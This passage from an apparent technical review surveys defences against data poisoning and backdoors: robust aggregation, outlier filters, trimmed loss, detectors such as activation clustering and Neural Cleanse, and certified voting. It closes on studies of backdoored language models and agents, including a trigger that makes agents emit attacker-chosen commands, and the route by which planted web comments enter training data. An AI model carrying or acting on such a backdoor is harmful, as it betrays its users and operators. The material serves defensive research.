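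Molodtsov and colleagues tested the methods on heart recordings from five hospitals, each with 10,000 to 20,000 records. The trial set was 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The table gives F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. F1 combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

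| Method | No attack | Random labels, 3 of 5 hospitals | Random updates, 3 of 5 | Reversed updates, 4 of 5 | Attack of Baruch and colleagues, 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centred clipping | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Centred clipping with mixing | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Zeno | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
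| Bant | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| AutoBant | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The mixing step averages each update with similar ones before clipping. Zeno and FLTrust are earlier methods that also use trusted data. Zeno scores updates on a small validation set, but its results depend on an estimate of the number of attackers. FLTrust favours updates that point in a similar direction to one the server computes itself.

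Bant was the only method in the table to score above 0.65 in every column. The comparison puts centred clipping at a disadvantage, because its guarantee covers at most 10% bad workers and every attack here involved at least 40%. AutoBant did badly with random labels despite its stronger theory. Molodtsov and colleagues note that its search gives attackers small but non-zero weights, which makes training less stable.

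All these methods depend on the trusted examples being clean and reasonably typical. If the trial set has no patients from one hospital, that hospital's honest updates could receive low scores. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that trusted data may be expensive or impossible to collect. A developer with plenty of it could train on that data alone.

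### Removing outliers from poisoned data

When the attacker contributes data instead of updates, the developer can look for unusual examples before training. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two filters for problems with two classes. Each uses the centre of a class, meaning the average of its examples:

- The sphere filter removes an example x with label y if it is too far from the centre μ of its class, that is, if ‖x − μ‖ > r.
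- The slab filter looks only along the line that joins the two class centres, and removes examples that are too far from their own centre in that direction.

A filter that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that adds a given amount of poison. For clean data plus a share ε of poison, and for any weights w, they define

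U(w) = average loss on the clean data + ε × (largest loss of any example the filter lets through)

The loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and adding the poisoned examples' loss can only make the total larger, since a loss is never negative. No poisoned example that survives the filter can have a loss above the largest one allowed. Training minimises the total loss, so the minimum can't exceed U(w), whichever w the developer uses to calculate it, and the lowest U(w) gives the tightest limit.

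For example, if some weights give an average clean loss of 0.05 and the worst permitted example has a loss of 2, 3% poison can raise the total to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.11. These experiments used SVMs, whose loss is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so an average loss of 0.11 means that at most 11% of examples are misclassified.

To find the lowest U(w), the algorithm repeatedly picks the most harmful example that the filter allows and adjusts the weights in response. The examples it picks also form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit, the limit is tight.

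| Dataset | Class centres | Poison added | Highest error under attack | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | True centres | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| Dogs or fish | True centres | 30% | 4% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | True centres | 3% | 23% | – |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 40% | – |
| Dogs or fish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 22% | – |

The filters protected both image datasets very well when they used the true centres. On the film reviews, however, 3% poison almost doubled the error from 12%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker far more ways to make poison that passes the filter.

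Using the true centres is also unrealistic, because a developer can only estimate them from the mixed data. When Steinhardt and colleagues used estimated centres, the error on the digits rose from about 1% to 40%. They could still certify the image datasets with up to 5% poison. The certificate also assumes that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples, and it requires a convex loss, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Calculating it requires clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on known datasets but not to certify a model trained on data that may already be poisoned.

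Other filters also depend on the data or model they are checking. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle because it relies on nearest neighbours, training loss or simplified versions of the data, all of which come from the training set or the model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reports that attackers who adapted to a range of these filters defeated them. A filter's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who knows about it.

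### Training on a trimmed loss

Instead of filtering once before training, a developer can let the model help choose what to leave out. Trimmed-loss training assumes that at most q of the N training examples are bad, and looks for the weights and the N − q examples that together give the lowest average loss:

minimise, over w and over every set S of N − q examples: (1 / (N − q)) × Σ fᵢ(w), summed over the examples i in S

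Trying every possible set of q examples to drop would take far too long, so the usual method alternates between fitting the model and choosing which examples to drop. It first fits the model to all the data and drops the q examples with the highest loss. It then refits the model to the rest and recalculates the loss on every example to choose a new set to drop. If each fit finds a minimum, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, so the process settles, although not necessarily on the best set.

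Suppose the ten numbers from the aggregation example are data points, and the model is a single number fitted to them by squared loss. The first fit is their average, −1. The point at −19 then has a loss of 324, while no other point has a loss above 4.84. With q = 1, the method drops −19 and refits to get 1.0. The loss of −19 is now 400, still the highest, so the next round would drop the same point and the process stops.

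For the digit classifier, a developer who suspected that 400 images were bad would keep the 7,600 with the lowest loss. Some of the discarded images would be clean but hard to read, or written in a rare style of handwriting. If the developer sets q too low, some poisoned images stay in the training set.

Trimmed-loss training also relies on poisoned examples having a high loss. Unlearnable examples have a low loss because their noise makes the labels very easy to predict. In a dataset that mixes them with clean images, trimmed-loss training would tend to keep the poisoned images and discard clean ones.

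## How are planted errors detected?

Checking for examples or updates that make the model worse rarely reveals planted errors, so detection methods look for side effects of the planted rule instead. The side effects a defender can look for depend on whether they have the training data, the finished model, or only the inputs that arrive once the model is in use.

### With the training data

A backdoored digit classifier can label two images "0" for different reasons. One image shows a 0, while the other shows a 9 with a trigger in the corner. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should appear in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output. Their method works as follows:

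1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example, and group them by label.
3. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, then split each label's examples into the two clusters that fit them best.
4. Decide whether either cluster contains poison.

The clustering program returns two clusters even for clean data, so the last step is to check whether either one is poisoned. The most reliable test was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and have the new network classify the removed examples. It gives most clean examples the label they already have, but assigns most poisoned ones to their original class. A quicker test compares the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70% to 30%, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85% to 15%.

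With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews. The attack on the film reviews had added the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and its main topics included the trigger along with "good" and "fun", which are unusual words for negative reviews.

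These tests used a lot of poison (10% to 33% of a class), all of it mislabeled. The method relies on poisoned examples resembling a class other than the one they're labeled as, which they don't do in a clean-label backdoor. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tried activation clustering on four clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10. It cut the attack success rate from 91% to 4% for one but left the other three at 89% or higher. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10, may not separate the poisoned features clearly from the clean ones.

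Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also used the network's internal features, but they looked for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, the defender subtracts the average feature vector R̄ from every example's features R(xᵢ). The defender then finds v, the direction in which these centred features vary most, known as the top singular direction. Each example's score is its squared projection onto that direction:

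τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose a class has ten images with two features each. Four clean images have features (0, 1), another four clean images have (0, −1), and two poisoned images have (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), so the centred features are (−2, 1) or (−2, −1) for the clean images and (8, 0) for the poisoned ones. The centred features vary most along the first feature, so v is (1, 0). Each clean image then scores 4, and each poisoned image scores 64.

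The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the two groups if the squared distance between their average features is at least

6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart at 10% poison and about 11σ apart at 5%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work with less separation.

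In most of the CIFAR-10 runs, which used 250 or 500 poisoned images, ten or fewer remained after the removal step. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% error of a clean network on the same images. The runs that left the most poison were mostly ones in which the backdoor had worked less well before removal. This makes sense because a trigger the network has learned strongly also stands out more in its features.

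The defender has to guess an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a bound of 250, it would remove 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean. Clean accuracy barely changed in the experiments, but a small dataset might not have so many examples to spare.

The method also fails when poisoned and clean features overlap. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the detector on the class they had poisoned, where 100 of the 800 images were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images it flagged were poisoned, although a random choice of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. Researchers still use the basic score. For example, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*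 (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

### With only the model

Someone who downloads a trained model usually can't inspect its training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself. They assume that a trigger is a small change that sends inputs from every other class to a single label. In a clean model, it should take a much larger change to have that effect.

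The search needs some clean images. For each label t, the defender looks for a mask m, which sets how strongly each pixel changes on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which sets the new colours. An image x becomes

(1 − m) × x + m × Δ

and the search minimises

(loss of the altered images with label t) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

The first term rewards changes that make the model assign label t to the images, and the second rewards small changes. The program adjusts λ so that the model assigns label t to more than 99% of the images.

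The defender then checks whether one label needs an unusually small change. Suppose the mask sizes for ten digits are 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66 and 12. Their median is 57, and the median distance from it is 5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 gives 7.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The size of 12 is 45 below the median, so its anomaly index is 45 / 7.4, or about 6. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its mask is unusually small and its index exceeds 2.

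In tests on six backdoored models and a clean version of each, every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one had an index below 2. For the digit-recognition model, the reconstructed trigger covered 12 pixels of the original 16 and appeared in the same place. The defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to repair a model, by adding it to some clean images, keeping their correct labels and continuing training. This brought the attack success rate below 7% in all six models, and accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 percentage points.

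Twelve models are a small sample, and the assumption excludes several kinds of backdoor. On German traffic signs, the outlier test missed triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. It also failed when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because small masks were then no longer unusual. Finding a trigger that works only on certain classes requires a separate search for each pair of source and target labels, which takes far more computation.

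A classifier trained to recognise backdoored models avoids some of these assumptions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones with varied triggers, using 2% of the available data. They put the same ten inputs through each model and trained a classifier to tell from the outputs whether the model was backdoored. They also adjusted the ten inputs during training to make the two groups easier to distinguish.

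Xu and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that their detector ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%. AUC averaged 97% across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. It was between 81% and 90% for network designs missing from the detector's training set. After they added random elements, AUC was around 90% against attackers who knew how the detector worked.

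The classifier still depends on the defender's practice backdoors resembling the attacker's, although it also detected several types it had not trained on. The time needed to prepare the practice models is a larger obstacle. Preparing the 4,096 small digit-recognition models took about 14 hours, after which checking a model took less than three milliseconds. A few hundred practice models were enough for fairly good results, but training even that many is impractical when each one takes weeks.

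### With the incoming inputs

A defender can also check inputs as they arrive. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the trigger overriding everything else in the image. The method blends each incoming image with, for example, 100 clean images. When an ordinary 8 is overlaid with a 5, a 3 or a 0, the model's answer changes or becomes less certain, but if the 8 carries a trigger for the label "7", the model keeps answering "7".

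The score is the average entropy of the model's outputs over the N blended copies:

H = −(1/N) × Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for copy n. A copy contributes almost nothing if the model gives nearly all the probability to one class, and one bit if it splits the probability evenly between two classes. The formula measures certainty on each copy, not whether all the copies receive the same answer. In practice certainty and agreement occur together, because blending normally makes a model's predictions uncertain.

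The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs, for instance so that 1% of them fall below it. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger and none with a heart-shaped one. It missed no triggered images in the CIFAR-10 and traffic sign tests. It also worked with a trigger that covered the whole image, which would be difficult for Neural Cleanse.

A false alarm rate of 1% can still be a problem in a busy service. If a million ordinary inputs and ten triggered ones arrive in a day, the defender gets about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. The defender also has nothing to detect until the attacker uses the trigger. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes, because blending inputs can hide the features those triggers depend on.

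Xu and colleagues compared these methods with their own. The table shows AUC for small triggers that always make the model predict the same label, and for "all-to-all" triggers that make it predict the class after the correct one.

| Method | MNIST, one label | CIFAR-10, one label | MNIST, all-to-all | CIFAR-10, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 73% | 86% | 100% | 77% |
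| Spectral signatures | 56% | 88% | 84% | 50% or less |
| Neural Cleanse | 92% | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| STRIP | 85% | 86% | 63% | 50% or less |
| Classifier of Xu and colleagues | 99.8% | 92% | 99.95% | 99% |

As Xu and colleagues point out, the comparison is unfair to spectral signatures and STRIP because neither was designed to judge a whole model. But it shows how much a method's results can worsen outside its original tests. Neural Cleanse flagged all six backdoored models in its main test but was little better than guessing on these CIFAR-10 networks. All-to-all triggers defeat it because no single small change sends every class to the same label.

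### Errors without a trigger

Chosen-input attacks are harder to find because they have no trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on many inputs, but an attack on one photograph doesn't require changing the photograph. Wang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their definition of a backdoor. STRIP also fails because the target photograph has no pattern that would keep the model's answer fixed when the photograph is blended with other images. The poisoned training examples may also lack a strong common feature, and in a clean-label attack their labels are correct.

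Some defences work on certain chosen-input attacks. Deep k-NN compares each training example with its k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the example if its label differs from the most common label among those neighbours. This suits feature collision, where a poisoned image labelled "dog" has nearly the same features as an image of a fish. EPIC removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. Meta-Sift ranks examples by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images.

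They tested all three on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. The table gives averages over 20 runs in which the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16.

| Attack | Deep k-NN: poison found / images removed | Meta-Sift | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 85 / 273 | 42 / 1,000 | 454 / 9,190 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 176 / 363 | 84 / 1,000 | 481 / 9,237 |
| Gradient matching | 39 / 225 | 51 / 1,000 | 60 / 20,174 |

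EPIC found most of the poison in the first two attacks but discarded nearly a fifth of the dataset. Against gradient matching, it discarded two-fifths of the dataset and found only 60 poisoned images, while removing the same number of images at random would have found about 200. Gradient matching doesn't require the poisoned images to sit near the target in feature space, which may explain why all three defences did badly against it.

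Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the gradient matching attack then succeeded in 10% of runs, compared with 95% without a defence. A low attack success rate after cleaning is therefore poor evidence that the defender found the poison.

People do little better. In a study cited by Han and colleagues, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images with altered features and correct labels.

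### Outvoting the poison

A defender can limit the effect of poison without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each example to a group based on its content, so adding an example never moves the others to different groups. Each model then classifies the input, and the most common answer is the final output.

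Each poisoned example enters one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 150 of 250 models classify an image as a 7, 60 as a 1 and 40 as something else. The attacker's best move is to turn votes for 7 into votes for 1, which narrows the gap by two each time. After 44 changes, 7 still wins by 106 votes to 104, and after 45 the two are tied at 105.

The result then depends on the rule for ties. If ties go to the 7, the prediction tolerates 45 poisoned examples. If they go to the 1, it tolerates 44. In general, the number is

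(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − b) / 2, rounded down

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The count covers examples that the attacker adds or deletes. Altering an existing example amounts to deleting one and adding another, possibly in different groups, so the same votes guarantee the answer against only 22 altered images.

The proof holds whatever the poison looks like, as long as training is repeatable, meaning that a group with unchanged data always produces the same model. The defender calculates the guarantee separately for each input, so it covers both chosen inputs and triggered inputs. It guarantees only that the poison did not change the models' answer, which may still be wrong.

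Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Turner and colleagues needed 75 poisoned images for a BadNets-style backdoor on CIFAR-10, so a guarantee against nine is too weak to rule out that attack. Splitting the training data into more groups would add votes but leave each model with less data. With 250 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on 200 images, and the ensemble loses accuracy.

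### After an incident

Once a planted error has caused harm, the defender has an input on which the attack worked. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, use this input to trace the error back to the training data. They group training examples by their effect on the model's weights, then estimate how the model would behave without each group, using a method that takes much less computation than retraining. If the wrong answer would be just as strong without a group, they rule that group out. Repeating this with finer groups leaves the examples responsible for the error.

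Tests covered three backdoor attacks with false labels and three clean-label attacks, on images and malware. In every case, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it identified at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The method works on chosen-input attacks because the incident reveals the target, which the defender could not have known earlier. But it can be used only if someone notices the error and the organisation has kept both the input and the training data.

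An investigation may also turn up a few confirmed poisoned examples, and SAGE uses these to find the rest. Han and colleagues assume that experts have verified 22 CIFAR-10 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones from the class the attacker altered. This is too few to train an ordinary classifier, so SAGE compares images using a network trained beforehand on a different collection, CIFAR-100. Every other training image gets a poison score:

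score = Σ exp(τ × sim) × g / Σ exp(τ × sim)

Both sums run over the verified images. For each one, g is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim is its similarity to the image under test. The parameter τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the image under test if its score is at least 0.5.

For example, let τ be 13, and suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all twenty clean ones. Each poisoned example then has about 49.4 times the weight of a clean one, since exp(13 × (0.9 − 0.6)) ≈ 49.4. The score is 98.8 / (98.8 + 20), or about 0.83, so SAGE removes the image.

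Against the three chosen-input attacks in the earlier table, SAGE found between 480 and 497 of the 500 poisoned images and removed at most 897 images in total. No attack succeeded in more than one of the 20 runs. Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points in the gradient matching tests. It fell almost as much there with Deep k-NN, which removed far fewer images, so the missing data is probably not the main cause of the drop.

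Results against clean-label backdoors were weaker. The table shows attack success rates after cleaning, when the attacker had poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE clusters activations from every layer.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% | 4% | 12% | 5% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% | 89% | 90% | 7% | 27% |
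| Wicked-Blended | 94% | 94% | 56% | 10% | 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% | 94% | 76% | 7% | 34% |
| Lowest clean accuracy | 95% | 90% | 90% | 46% | 93% |

FLARE suppressed the attacks best, but only by discarding so much data that the model became nearly useless. SAGE kept the model accurate but left some backdoors working a third to almost half of the time.

Finding the two verified poisoned images is also harder than it sounds. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images they see, they would have to examine about 1,400 random images to find two. The search would be much shorter if an incident pointed to particular training examples. Han and colleagues didn't test what happens if a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean. They warn that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would make the attack somewhat less effective.

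### Backdoors that no test can find

All the detection methods above assume something about the attack, such as separated features, a small trigger or a trigger that overrides the rest of the image. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose many cat photos in a dataset show cats wearing hats, and the model learns to answer "cat" whenever it sees a hat. An attacker may have added those photos, or cat owners may simply like hats. The dataset could be identical in both cases, so no analysis of the dataset alone can distinguish them, however much computing power the defender has.

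This argument does not apply to every trigger. A person who sees a white square on hundreds of mislabelled digits knows it doesn't belong there, because people know things that aren't in the dataset. But there is evidence that natural features can behave like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found patterns that work as backdoors in models nobody had attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish images with these patterns from clean ones.

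Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They prove that an algorithm can then identify the poisoned examples, given good enough estimates of how each training example affects the model's predictions. The guarantee doesn't apply if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a different limit, which depends on the defender's computing power. If digital signatures are secure, no computationally efficient test that uses only the model's outputs can find their signature-based backdoor, described earlier. Someone who can read the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures.

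Their second construction withstands even that inspection. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method in which the trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and then trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer draws the weights from a rigged distribution containing a secret pattern, which lets the trainer change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. If a certain problem used in cryptography is as hard as is commonly assumed, no efficient test can distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones, even with the full model and the training data.

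This theorem applies to a trainer who controls the random numbers, not to someone who only contributes data, and it covers one fairly simple learning method. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for a basic type of network with one hidden layer, but not for the deep networks in the experiments above. A customer could block this particular attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the trainer used them.

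An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. The 2022 paper itself suggested evaluating the model on randomly altered copies of each input and averaging the answers, which can help when the correct answer changes smoothly from one input to the next. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In the simplest case, the correct answer f is a linear function of the input without a constant term, so for any r

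f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a model is wrong on the triggered input x but right on 99% of random inputs. The defender draws a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If x + r is as random as r, both answers are right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with other random r's and taking the most common result gives the correct answer for x, but doesn't show whether x carried a trigger.

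The proofs apply however the attacker built the model, as long as it is accurate on ordinary inputs. But they only cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a function largely determined by a small number of wave-like components. Nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign in a photograph is such a task, so these results are not yet a working defence for image classifiers.

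## Does the distinction hold for large language models?

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). It can answer a prompt in countless ways, so no single accuracy figure describes it. Developers instead measure its loss on text held out of training and its scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. Both are averages over ordinary material, so they should reveal a model that has become worse overall but miss one that misbehaves only after a trigger. Experiments strongly support the prediction about triggers. Much less evidence exists on attacks that make a language model worse overall, though *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists both kinds of poisoning.

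### Held-out loss and benchmarks

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in the digit classifier, but the model now chooses among tens of thousands of tokens instead of ten digits. For N held-out tokens,

L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often convert this into perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 tokens.

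If an attack lowers the probability of every correct token by a tenth, perplexity rises from 20 to 22.2, which a developer with a baseline would notice. Now suppose a backdoor makes the model predict gibberish after a trigger. Most held-out sets would not contain the trigger at all. Even if it appeared once in ten million held-out tokens, and the model gave each of the next 500 tokens a probability of 1 in 100,000, perplexity would rise only from 20.00 to 20.01.

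Benchmarks have the same limitation, as they test only what their questions cover. Common ones include ARC (school science), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues).

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest poisoning experiment published up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

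The researchers trained each model size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" because earlier research found that it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest models trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

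A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded.

With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. Output without the trigger stayed normal throughout. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

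Charts in Anthropic's summary of the study suggest that 100 documents were too few because training ended before the backdoor took hold. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered output began to break down only after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the effect was near its peak by 200 to 300.

The result agrees with Manoj and Blum's theory, in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not depend on the number of clean examples. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

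The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in two other experiments. One resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The other fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages in the same way. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

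Benchmarks did not reveal the backdoors in Pythia, because every backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the clean model on all eight. A second test, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shows how benchmark scores can mislead in the other direction. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned this model on 1,000 examples, either none or 100 of which taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and then asked it 100 questions from each benchmark.

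| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning without poison lowered the scores even more than fine-tuning with it, partly because the unpoisoned model had got used to answering in prose and often failed to give the letter of its chosen answer. A developer who compared the poisoned model with the original would see a large drop and might suspect an attack, but the drop alone would not show that the model had been poisoned.

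### Why "denial of service" is a backdoor here

Under the definitions used here, the gibberish attack is targeted, and specifically a backdoor, because the model writes gibberish only after the trigger and works normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues call it "denial of service", a computer security term for making a system unusable, which makes it sound like an availability attack, the kind that earlier sections matched with convergence attacks. The gibberish attack resembles the older attack on a spam filter that blocked one chosen message, since both deny a service in selected cases. Anthropic suggests a similar use, putting the trigger on a website so that models fail whenever they retrieve its pages.

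The trigger determines how the attack is classified. If the trigger were a common word such as "the", nearly all output would be gibberish and the attack would be a convergence attack. Held-out loss would reveal the attack immediately. Rarer words would fall between a convergence attack and one that plants chosen errors.

### Does the backdoor reach the finished model?

The 72 models had only been through pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from web text. Developers then train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but Souly and colleagues did not do this with the models that had the gibberish backdoor. They also leave open whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters or applies to more complex behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that planting gibberish with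 250 documents does not prove that the same number could teach a leading model to steal data.

Smaller tests suggest that later training can remove a backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. A short round of training that taught the model to answer German questions in English then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning.

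Other backdoors have survived. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

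Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced the malicious command. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents gave the command in at most 0.06% of samples. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

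In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. That is ten times as many documents as the gibberish study used, but they were much shorter, so the total poisoned text was similar (about 500,000 tokens, compared with 420,000). A small, fixed amount of poison therefore does not make every backdoor reliable. The two experiments differ in both the planted behaviour and the later training, so they don't show which of these made the attack weaker.

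### Getting poisoned text into the training data

Anthropic argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they can write than by whether those documents enter the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments posted on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments on saved pages instead of posting them, and ran the results through the filters of one open dataset:

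- 3.4% of pages had a comment section.
- The tool that extracts text from web pages kept the comment in 71.9% of those cases.
- 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Sites that block bots would raise that number, and other developers' filters could raise or lower it.

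Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed denial-of-service gibberish but kept about two-thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose. The documents in the 250-document study might therefore not survive rewriting.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments could make a model favour one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how much more often models preferred the attacker's choice when 0.1% of their training tokens were poisoned, compared with clean models of the same size.

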